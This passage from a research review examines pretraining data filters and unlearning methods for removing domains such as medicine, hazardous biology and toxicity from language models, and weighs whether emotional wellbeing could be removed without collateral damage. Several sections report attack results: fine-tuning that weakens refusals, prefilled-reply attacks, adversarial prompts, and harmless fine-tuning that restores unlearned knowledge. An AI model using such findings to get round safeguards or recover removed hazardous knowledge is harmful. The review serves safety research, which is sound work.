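On Wikipedia, masking raised the loss on biology more than either filter did. It also slightly raised the loss on unrelated subjects such as culture and history, by about as much as cutting the baseline's training by 5%. Both filters lowered the loss on those subjects, because every model trained for the same number of steps and the filtered models spent more of those steps on other articles.

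The adjacent set consisted of medicine, chemistry and environment articles. Loss on this set was highest with the strict filter, as expected, since that filter removed those subjects from training. The weak filter kept every article with those labels, and they appeared slightly more often in that model's training than in the baseline's, yet the model's loss on them was still higher.

Labelling may account for part of this rise. Each article had only one label, so an article on a disease-causing bacterium could have been labelled as biology and removed. But the rise would also be expected if biology articles help a model understand medicine. Either way, a filter meant to spare neighbouring subjects can still reduce a model's capability in them.

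### Medicine, one token at a time

Rathi and Radford removed medicine from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared a document filter with the two token filters described earlier. Loss masking ignores the model's errors on medical words, and token removal also replaces those words with a placeholder.

They report the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. In efficient training, compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore means that the model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 21 million. With document filtering, it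 does as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million.

A slowdown is roughly the inverse of a compute ratio, so 7,000 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.00014. That is far lower than GRAM's 0.7, but the two figures were measured differently. Rathi and Radford removed non-medical words from their medical test set, while Roland and colleagues scored whole papers, including the ordinary English. Rathi and Radford also used smaller, fully trained models for comparison, whereas Roland and colleagues used an early stage of a model of the same size. The 7,000 figure also seems to be extrapolated, because an ordinary model with 21 million parameters would be smaller than any Rathi and Radford trained.

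The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. The token-filtered models' replies to common health questions were 10 to 20 times less correct than the baseline's. One reply described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

The researchers saw no noticeable loss on subjects they wanted to keep, although their chart of the results shows a slight drop in biology after token filtering. They also compared token and document filters at many levels of strictness, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens from the training data of models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss in medicine, token filtering caused less loss in biology. This makes sense because a document filter also removes the harmless text in each document it discards.

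A model without medical knowledge can still learn to refuse medical questions, but how well it does so depends on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new health questions, the model with token removal refused about twice as often as the baseline, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the baseline, and the model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

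The researchers suggest that a filtered model can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. This may not work for emotional wellbeing, because words such as "father", "died" and "sorry" would still be common in the remaining training data. The filtered models also had trouble distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A model that lost similar distinctions within emotional wellbeing could treat a request for a condolence note and a message from someone in crisis in much the same way.

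### How much harmless text a filter discards

A filter makes two kinds of mistake. Low precision means that much of the text it removes is harmless. Recall is the share of the domain's text that the filter catches, so low recall means that it leaves a lot behind. If the domain makes up a share π of the corpus, and the filter has precision p and recall r, then

- text removed = π · r / p
- harmless text removed = (text removed) · (1 − p)
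- domain text missed = π · (1 − r)

*Beyond Data Filtering* reports that O'Brien's team used a classifier with 44% precision at 98% recall, which removed over 8% of the training data. If it had removed exactly 8%, 56% of that text would have been harmless, or about 4.5% of the corpus. The other 3.5% would have been hazardous, and the classifier would have missed hazardous text equal to about 0.07% of the corpus.

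This calculation may combine the precision of one filter with the share removed by another, because O'Brien and colleagues attribute the removal of 8.42% of documents to their list of key terms, not to the classifier. Their final corpus allows a rough check. The key terms alone removed 9.36% of it, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, so the classifier labelled as harmless 4.4% of the corpus that the key terms had flagged. That is close to the 4.5%, but it excludes any harmless text that the classifier wrongly labelled harmful.

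No one has published comparable figures for emotional wellbeing, so the last two columns of this table use **invented numbers** to show how the calculation might change for a diffuse domain that makes up 15% of a corpus.

| | Hazardous biology | Diffuse domain, moderate filter (invented) | Diffuse domain, thorough filter (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain's share of corpus | 3.6% | 15% | 15% |
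| Recall | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Precision | 44% | 60% | 40% |
| Text removed | 8.0% | 22.5% | 36.8% |
| Harmless text removed | 4.5% | 9.0% | 22.1% |
| Domain text missed | 0.07% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The thorough filter discards over a fifth of the corpus by mistake, yet still leaves in text it should have removed. That text makes up 0.3% of the corpus, a larger share than all the virology in the GRAM experiment.

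These results depend heavily on the assumption that harmless text is harder to tell apart from a diffuse domain. A domain's size does not make a filter less precise. The filter in the hazardous biology example wrongly removes about 4.6% of harmless text, while the thorough filter in the table wrongly removes 26%. With the 4.6% error rate and 98% recall, a filter for the diffuse domain would have a precision of 79% and would discard only 4.0% of the corpus by mistake. If software could recognise emotional wellbeing as reliably as hazardous biology, we should therefore expect much less damage from labelling.

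Precision also depends on whose labels count as correct. Suppose another labeller defined the domain more narrowly and placed only 6% of the corpus in it, all within the 22.5% that the moderate filter removes. By this labeller's standard, the filter would have a precision of 27% and would discard 16.5% of the corpus by mistake.

Filtering tokens instead of documents would keep some harmless text, and it might not require labels for individual tokens. Rathi and Radford found that token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked only slightly worse. However, when they flipped labels at random, even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but in their experiments this made the models worse in all areas.

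### What carries over to a diffuse domain

| Source | Left out | Model size (parameters) | Removed domain | Neighbouring subjects | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roland and colleagues | Virology and three other domains, 0.25% of tokens each | 50 million to 5 billion | Compute ratio about 0.7 at 200 million | Not tested | Compute ratio 0.99 at 800 million (filtering) |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology, 8% to 9% of documents (strong filter) | 6.9 billion | About chance when the model rates answers separately | Minor effect, with virology and medical genetics excluded | No apparent net loss |
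| *Beyond Data Filtering* | Biology, 3.7% of tokens (weak filter) | 254 million | Higher loss | Higher loss | Lower loss |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine, as whole documents or as single tokens | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Close to chance on medical exams | Slight drop in biology (token filters) | No noticeable loss |

These results only weakly support the idea that removing broader domains causes more spillover. Removing biology or medicine did some damage to neighbouring subjects, and nobody detected much damage around the narrower hazards. But the two experiments on narrower hazards did not test the subjects closest to what they removed. They also used different models and tests from the biology and medicine experiments, and a change in loss can reveal damage too small to affect an exam score.

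The experiments show that a developer can remove a technical domain and keep most of a model's general ability, even when the filter also removes a lot of harmless text. One reason may be that technical subjects depend on facts and terms that appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works well for precise knowledge and less well for propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text. Competence with a user's feelings does not fit neatly into either category, because some of it is knowledge, such as what people usually find comforting after a death, but much of it is judgement that a model could learn from almost any text about people.

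A token filter would also have fewer identifiable tokens to remove. In the bereavement email, it could remove the statement that the user's father has died, but not the tact, which isn't in any particular word.

The children's stories perhaps come closest to testing a diffuse domain, because topics such as deadlines or cultural traditions use the same everyday words as other stories. When Roland and colleagues filtered out such topics, the models averaged a compute ratio of 0.78 on them, and brief fine-tuning raised it to 0.87. The ratio on the other stories was 0.96. This fits the prediction that a diffuse domain is hard to remove because models can learn much of it from the remaining text. However, these models had only 26 million parameters, and filtering tends to be less effective in small models, whatever the domain.

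None of the four experiments tested ordinary tasks that draw on the missing domain without being about it. For medicine, such a task might be planning a holiday for someone with a heart condition. Rathi and Radford tested their models on everyday instructions and found no major loss, but they had first removed the medical questions. Removing them was a sensible way to check unrelated abilities, but for emotional wellbeing the same step might well remove the bereavement email and many of the other requests where a loss would matter most.

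## Pretraining experiments: leaving out toxic text

Toxic language, which developers have filtered out of pretraining data for years, is the tested domain most similar to emotional wellbeing. Both are diffuse. Toxicity is a quality of how people write rather than a body of facts, and readers disagree about which text is toxic. The same word may be hurtful when a stranger shouts it and affectionate between friends, and a historian may need to quote it.

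One important difference is that developers want a model to recognise abuse but not write it, so they count losing the ability to write abuse as a success. The bereavement email requires a model that can both recognise grief and write with it in mind. Toxic text is also probably rarer, and slurs or obscenities often make it easy to identify.

Filtering of this kind is still common. *Apertus* (2025) reports scoring documents in nine languages for an open multilingual model and dropping the 5% in each language that looked most toxic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other "not safe for work" content from another model's data. Removing a fixed share of documents also removes harmless ones whenever the toxic share is smaller. If 2.1% to 4.1% of pages are toxic, as Mendu and colleagues estimated, then at best 42% to 82% of the pages a 5% cut removes would be toxic,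 though the Apertus team defined toxicity differently.

### Whose text the filters remove

Early filters were often lists of words. The original version of C4, a web corpus used to train many language models, left out every document containing any word on a list of obscenities. Dodge and colleagues documented in 2021 that such blocklists also suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers (recounted in Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, 2026). Also in 2021, Welbl and colleagues and, separately, Albert Xu and colleagues found that detoxified models became worse at predicting text about minority groups or in their dialects.

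Stranisci and colleagues tested two word lists and two classifiers on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. At least one of these filters flagged 72,659 sentences. Among these, the list of sexual vocabulary used for C4 flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mention transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mention women and 47.3% of those that mention men. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a smaller share of sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than about cisgender people (5.7%). These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they do not measure how much of all writing about a group the filters would remove.

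Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. This probably overstates the filters' error rate, because the team picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students gave the same verdict 85% of the time, but their agreement was only 0.46 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They marked 14 sentences for removal as hate speech or discrimination, but wanted to keep 16 others as first-person testimony. Context matters because people who describe abuse they have suffered often repeat the abuser's words. One of the classifiers also flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts.

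### What a filtered model loses

Filter audits don't measure what a model loses when text is removed. To measure this, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They scored documents with Perspective API, a tool that estimates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be toxic, and removed those above a threshold, trying five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. Before each test, they fine-tuned every model on examples of the task. The tests included three datasets on recognising toxic language and 30 on answering questions.

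The filtered models wrote less toxic text, but they were worse at recognising it and at answering questions in most subject areas. All the models had the same fine-tuning, so the difference must come from pretraining. Training on labelled examples did not make up for it.

The smaller amount of text does not fully explain this, because Longpre and colleagues also tested a filter that removed low-quality documents, and it improved performance even though it shrank the corpus. The most toxic documents tended to score higher for quality than the least toxic ones. In the Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources, books were the longest, most readable and most toxic documents. A toxicity filter may therefore remove many novels, perhaps because their characters insult and threaten one another. Novels are also one source from which a model might learn tact, and a filter for emotional wellbeing would probably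 remove even more of them.

In a very small corpus, though, the amount of text may matter most. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used BabyLM, a corpus for training small models cheaply, in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping those sentences significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly lowered its performance. Dropping an equal number of harmless sentences lowered performance just as much but reduced bias less. When a larger model rewrote the toxic sentences instead, performance improved slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little.

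### Adding abuse to make it easier to suppress

If filtering weakens a model's grasp of toxicity, adding toxic text might strengthen it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, then repeated the training with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, added in steps up to 25%. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so adding 4chan posts did not reduce the amount of clean text.

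Their proposed mechanism builds on superposition, the overlap between feature directions. They define the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j ≠ i

Here each v is a unit vector in a feature's direction. Li and colleagues first trained toy models that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. When they gave a model few examples of a feature, that feature's direction overlapped heavily with those of other features. With more examples, the overlap fell sharply, towards the average for the other features.

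By the earlier arithmetic, deleting a direction removes 64% of a neighbouring feature when the overlap is 0.8, which was typical in the toy models. It removes 18% when the overlap is 0.43, the lowest average possible with 12 features in four dimensions. Suppressing toxicity may therefore do less damage to other features in a model trained on plenty of toxic text.

In the larger models, the researchers used a less direct measure, training simple classifiers on the output of each attention head to tell whether a text was toxic. These classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate, on average, in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the clean one, and more of them were especially accurate. The signal for toxicity was therefore clearer, but it did not necessarily overlap less with other features.

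The team then tried to make the models less toxic by prompting for respectful text, steering (shifting the output of 30 attention heads away from toxicity), fine-tuning on good replies, and preference training on pairs of better and worse replies. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, and loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

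| Later treatment | Clean model: toxicity | Clean model: loss | Model with 10% 4chan: toxicity | Model with 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.27 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 2.73 |

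The model with 4chan data started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did far less damage to its predictions. However, strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. If toxicity were simply better separated from everything else in the model with 4chan data, strong steering should have raised its loss by less than the clean model's. The advantage seems to be that weak steering was enough to reduce its toxicity.

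The size of the benefit also varied. Ordinary fine-tuning gained less than two points from the 4chan data. On a second set of prompts, weak steering brought toxicity down to 20.09 with 4chan data and 24.83 without, a much smaller gap than on ToxiGen. Adding more than 10% 4chan data made the steered models more toxic again. The researchers also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to make them misbehave. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the model with 4chan data and 46% on the clean one, a difference of 15 prompts that could be chance.

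If the toy result holds for emotional wellbeing, a filter that misses some text might be a poor first step before steering. The model would still see a few scattered examples, and the features it learned from them would overlap heavily with others. Steering the model away from those features could then do more damage than steering an unfiltered model. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Whether safe text is enough

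In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (least safe) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. Such fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals even though the material is harmless.

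After these steps, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. The model pretrained only on text rated 0 complied with 43.8%. The researchers think this is because it had never seen unsafe patterns and so had not learned how to respond to them. Adding rewritten versions of moderately unsafe text reduced compliance to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests brought it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons based on those dialogues brought it to 20.0%.

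The rewriting kept the subject but changed how the text treated it. For example, a web page about a souvenir postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Such text differs from the original in many ways besides adding an explanation, so these later gains may not have come from exposure to harmful subjects. Only the first comparison isolates the effect of filtering, which was five points.

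O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of one of these filtered models and found that it did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), several of whom were also on the Maini team, trained models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining before adding the rewritten and refusal data. With ordinary sampling and before any instruction training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The safest models were those given the other data after 20% or 60% of pretraining.

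Training only on safe text may also have reduced the model's knowledge. It answered 6.0% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with the rewritten data from the start. But it also scored lower on school mathematics, 4.9% against 7.4%, and a model seems unlikely to learn much arithmetic from harmful web pages. Sam and colleagues attribute the better scores to the quality of the synthetic text, which would explain both differences.

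In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found a related effect near the end of pretraining. They gave copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model different final batches of 500 million tokens. One copy received ordinary web text, while another received harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. After the same instruction training, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training for general helpfulness then cut the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points, but the other copy's by only 24.0.

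A third batch discussed values and how models should behave, without the harmful scenarios, and gave little or no protection. This suggests that general statements of principle are not enough, though what helps could be the harmful scenarios, the critiques or the combination. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found a similar pattern for text about AI systems. Adding stories of well-behaved AI improved behaviour more than filtering out discussion of misbehaving AI. Many of those stories described an AI that considered a bad action and rejected it.

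The breadth of a filter also matters. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial world of drugs and their effects and trained 135-million-parameter models on text about it. They counted text as harmful only if it started from an injury and named a drug that causes it. Text that started from a drug and listed its side effects contained the same facts but counted as harmless.

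A narrow filter removed only the harmful text. The model could still work out many of the harmful answers by reversing what it had learned about side effects, and attackers who supplied the start of its reply succeeded 30.6% of the time. A broad filter removed all text about harmful effects, which cut the attackers' success rate to nearly zero but also reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. If those questions included some about side effects, much of the drop may come directly from losing the information the filter removed, though a patient would still notice the loss.

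These experiments give some support to the argument that a model must know about something to respond well to it, but they do not show that it has to learn from raw abuse. Li, Chen and colleagues found a benefit from raw abuse, but Maini and colleagues got much better results by adding rewritten and explanatory text than by leaving the raw text in. Explanations may be a weaker substitute for raw text in the domain of emotional wellbeing. A model could learn from an essay about mourning what bereaved people find comforting, but it would probably still need to see letters and messages in which people express that comfort well.

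### Why medicine turned out differently

Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. One might have expected the opposite from the experiments on toxic text. At least four differences between the experiments could explain this.

The results may differ partly because of when refusals were measured. Rathi and Radford tested them straight after refusal training. At that stage, all the models in Maini and colleagues' main comparison, which did not include the model trained only on safe text, also refused nearly every harmful request. They differed only after the mathematics fine-tuning. The medical models might have lost their refusals too after a similar step. But timing cannot be the whole explanation, because Sam and colleagues saw a disadvantage from safe-only training even before instruction training.

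The medical model trained with a document filter had trouble learning to refuse. Longpre et al. and Maini et al. also removed whole documents, which may partly explain their results. Removing individual tokens would be harder for toxicity than for medicine, because an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words. A filter that deleted only slurs would leave much of the hostility in place.

The main experiments on both subjects used models with 1 to 1.8 billion parameters, so model size probably doesn't explain the contrast. Results could still differ in today's much larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with a large enough model and enough training, unfiltered web text gave a lower loss than any filtered version. That study tested filters for quality, not toxicity, but it suggests that bad text does little harm to large models.

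How much exposure to toxic text a model needs may also depend on the size of its corpus. The best mixture in the 4chan experiment contained about two billion toxic tokens, which would be only 0.02% of a ten-trillion-token corpus. A filter that misses some toxic text would leave a large model with plenty if the absolute amount matters, but it might not if the share matters. Lu and colleagues found that their 500 million tokens had almost no effect on a model that had already trained on about four trillion, which suggests that the effect does not depend on the amount alone.

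Rathi and Radford suggest that their filtered models learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. In support, they found that simple classifiers could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the baseline, and that the gap shrank as the models grew. A model trained without toxic text cannot rely on unfamiliarity in this way, because it has still seen nearly all the same words in other contexts.

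This explanation fits the evidence best, although no one has tested it by filtering medicine and toxicity from the same model in the same way. If it is right, emotional wellbeing should behave more like toxicity than like medicine. Familiarity would help little in telling an insult from a victim's account of it, because the two can share almost every word.

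## Unlearning experiments: removing knowledge from a trained model

Few developers can retrain a large model every time they want to remove something from it. Unlearning needs only a short run of extra training. But a trained model's parameters already serve many purposes, so changing them can damage abilities that a model trained on filtered data would have kept. Researchers have removed knowledge of biology and hacking techniques, as well as facts about novels or invented people, and some have measured the effect on closely related knowledge. No unlearning experiment appears to have targeted emotional wellbeing.

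### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the forget set, and most versions also keep lowering it on the retain set. They minimise

loss(retain) − λ · loss(forget)

where λ sets how hard the method pushes. This quantity has no minimum, because the loss on the forget set can keep rising forever.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent quickly reduced a model's usefulness on other tasks to zero and made it write gibberish. In a simple classifier, they traced the collapse to the step size, which does not shrink once the model has forgotten an example. Adding a retain term did not prevent the collapse.

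Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p is the probability that the current model gives to a text, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a constant. The gradient for each text is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as p falls. With β = 1, it is 0.18 when p is a tenth of p₀. NPO therefore makes smaller updates on text the model has already forgotten, which makes damage to anything else less likely.

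Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. When they tried to remove 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain term made the model forget them convincingly while preserving most of its usefulness. Giving the retain term more weight also improved the forgetting, up to a point. They suspect the term helped the model keep its general style of answering while it lost the facts.

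Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes an early version called CUT, which minimises a weighted sum of two terms at one layer:

- forget term: |h(x) − (h₀(x) + c·u)|², averaged over the forget set
- retain term: |h(x) − h₀(x)|², averaged over the retain set

Here h(x) and h₀(x) are the current and original models' activations for a text x, u is a direction, and c sets the strength of the push. CUT found u by comparing the activations for a prompt describing a novice in a hazardous subject with those for a prompt describing an expert. RMU uses a random direction instead, which presumably leaves later layers with activations they cannot use. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises such methods for disturbing activations regardless of which features this changes, which is a problem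 when two domains share features.

All three methods protect only the text in the retain set. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, show why nearby text outside it is at risk. Suppose that an update of size |Δθ| moves the model's representation of one text by |Δz|. If a second text's representation lies at a distance d from the first, it must move by at least

|Δz| − L · d · |Δθ|

where L limits how much the effect of an update can differ between nearby texts. Every text within a certain distance must therefore move too. A small movement may do no harm, but a large one will probably change what the model writes.

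The results for CUT fit this account. It reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where chance is 25%. The model's MMLU average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but this small change hid sharp drops in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to what the researchers had removed. The model did about as well as before in college biology and college computer science.

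The researchers used Wikipedia articles for the retain set instead of the harmless biology and security texts they had collected, because CUT worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. Training on similar text tended to restore the knowledge they were trying to remove. A developer removing emotional wellbeing would face the same problem. Encyclopedia articles would do little to preserve the model's ability to help with the bereavement email, but a retain set of sympathetic letters might undo the removal.

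### Testing whether entanglement causes the damage

The geometric argument predicts more spillover when a model represents two domains in similar ways. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed a measure of this similarity, now known as the variance entanglement score. Let φ be the model's representation of an example, and let μ(R), μ(F) and μ be the average representations of the retain set, the forget set and all the data. The score is a ratio:

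- top: the average of |φ − μ(R)|² over the retain set, plus the average of |φ − μ(F)|² over the forget set
- bottom: half of |μ(R) − μ|² + |μ(F) − μ|²

The numerator measures how widely each set is spread, and the denominator measures how far apart their centres are. A higher score means more entanglement. If the centres move twice as far apart and the spread stays the same, the score falls to a quarter of its previous value.

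Zhao and colleagues tested unlearning methods on image classifiers, using forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high scores. Every method did worse with the high-scoring set than with the low-scoring one. The methods with the largest drop train the model on wrong labels for the images it should forget. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model then gives the same wrong labels to similar images in the retain set. They could change the score only by choosing different images, so other differences between the images might explain the result.

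Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model while keeping the data the same. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using the selective gradient masking from *Beyond Data Filtering* to separate biology from other subjects. They applied masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training run and trained normally before that. After training, they kept the part of the network reserved for biology so that the models would still know the subject.

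The researchers checked the separation by comparing the models' final-layer activations for 1,024 texts from each domain. The variance entanglement score and two other measures all showed that more masking moved biology further from everything else. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models fell into two groups.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. The first was gradient ascent with a retain term, weighted towards tokens that the model predicts confidently, and the second was RMU. The third, weight divergence regularisation, trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters as far as possible from their original values. It never uses the forget set, so it could damage anything the retain set does not cover. None of the methods trained on the adjacent set, which again consisted of articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

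The team compared the models at equal forgetting, when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. With both gradient ascent and RMU, the loss on retained text had by then risen about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the most separated ones. With weight divergence the ratio was only about 1.3, and the differences were within the margin of error. RMU did roughly a hundredth as much damage to retained text as weight divergence, so even a fourfold difference was small in absolute terms.

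The damage was greater on adjacent text than on distant text, as expected, because adjacent text is closer to biology and was not in the retain set. With gradient ascent, the damage to adjacent text was again about four times greater in the most entangled model. Weight divergence gave the same order as before, but with overlapping errors, and RMU gave no clear order.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change only entanglement, because masking may have altered other properties of the models. An obvious candidate is where knowledge is stored, since masking gathers knowledge of biology into a small group of parameters. Unlearning may then do less damage simply because it has less of the network to change. The comparison also rests largely on two groups of models, with one model at each level of masking. Still, every model had the same training data and underwent the same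 unlearning methods, so this is better evidence that entanglement causes spillover than Zhao and colleagues could offer.

Nobody appears to have calculated the score for emotional wellbeing, and the result would be hard to interpret. Every text must go in either the forget set or the retain set, and moving borderline texts such as the bereavement email from one to the other would change the score even if the model stayed the same.

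### Benchmarks in which the two sets overlap

Most unlearning tests use forget and retain sets with little in common, which can make a method look more precise than it is. Three benchmarks use overlapping sets instead.

*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes 120 invented professors in five documents, each written in a different style. Every document covers the same 60 professors, plus 12 unique to it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on all five documents and then tried to make it forget one. A model trained only on the other four would still know the 60 shared professors, so by the paper's standard, unlearning should leave those facts intact.

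The table shows some of the results. The first three columns measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones, and the last is an average over six standard tests.

| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document (lower is better) | Shared facts | Facts only in the other documents | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
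| Gradient ascent with retain term | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| NPO with retain term | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

Across all nine methods, the score on shared facts was 25% to 66% lower than the retrained model's, while general ability was at most 12% lower. A developer who ran only the standard tests would have missed most of the damage. The methods also didn't fully remove the target knowledge, as even the best left a score of 24.3 on facts from the forgotten document. Further unlearning would probably have removed more shared knowledge.

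Jeung and colleagues stopped each run once the score on facts from the other documents fell below 70, so the losses in that column partly reflect their stopping rule. The model had also learned all these facts in a brief round of fine-tuning, and knowledge learned gradually in pretraining might be harder or easier to separate.

*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) combines forbidden and harmless material in the same question. In one example, a user asks whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. This is an ordinary medical question, but the toxin in Botox can also serve as a biological weapon. The bereavement email is similar because it is an office task that mentions a death.

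One test combines a question the model should no longer be able to answer with a harmless one it should still answer. After gradient ascent on a hazardous-knowledge forget set, a model's answers to the harmless questions had an overlap of 0.23 with the original model's answers. The overlap fell to 0.06 when each harmless question followed a hazardous one. One model could still give a garbled version of Euler's theorem when asked about it alone, but not after a question about cloning part of a norovirus.

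This test probably exaggerates the damage. Hu and colleagues give no comparable score for the original model on the joined questions, and a model answering two questions at once has less room for each answer. In the norovirus example, even the original model stated Euler's theorem differently when the question about it came second.

Their multiple-choice test is easier to interpret. They replaced one wrong answer in MMLU questions with a term common in the forget set. For instance, an algebra question listed the name of a viral protein among its options. This lowered the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU from 61.0% to 49.7%. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO hardly changed, and some improved. Hu and colleagues suggest that those methods make forbidden terms improbable, which helps the model rule them out.

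RMU therefore seems to disturb a model whenever certain terms appear, whatever the task. This is a minor problem if the terms are names of viral proteins, which few people use. It would be much worse for words such as "died", "sorry" and "lonely".

In a third test, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless text. On the same hazardous-knowledge set, loosely related text raised the overlap between the gradient ascent model's answers and the original answers from 0.12 to 0.31. General college biology raised it to 0.17, and meaningless filler raised it to 0.15. Developers who removed knowledge of emotional wellbeing and then fine-tuned the model on everyday conversations would inevitably include related text, which might bring back some of what they had removed.

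The third benchmark concerns dual-use concepts, which have both harmful and harmless uses. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, paired 2,583 harmful responses with harmless responses about the same concept, covering 68 concepts such as cybersecurity and disinformation. They fine-tuned models on both halves, then tried to unlearn the harmful one. Another model scored the replies for harmfulness and helpfulness, and the difference between the two averages is called contextual separation. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

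| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO (a simpler form of NPO) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Refusal training | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent made the model safe mainly by leaving it unable to do useful tasks. RMU did better, but its separation was only half that of the model never trained on the harmful half. The gap may narrow in larger models. In the Qwen family, RMU's separation rose from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion, although SimNPO's stayed at 0.41 from 7 to 32 billion.

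Kale and Harris found that separation depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. On the Llama model, all four methods did especially well on social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. This is perhaps the concept closest to understanding people's feelings, so the result is some evidence that methods can separate uses of social knowledge. But social engineering was not among the three best-separated concepts on the smallest Qwen model. The harmless responses also came from a much newer model than the harmful ones, so differences in style may have made the two easier to tell apart.

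### Confining the change to unused directions

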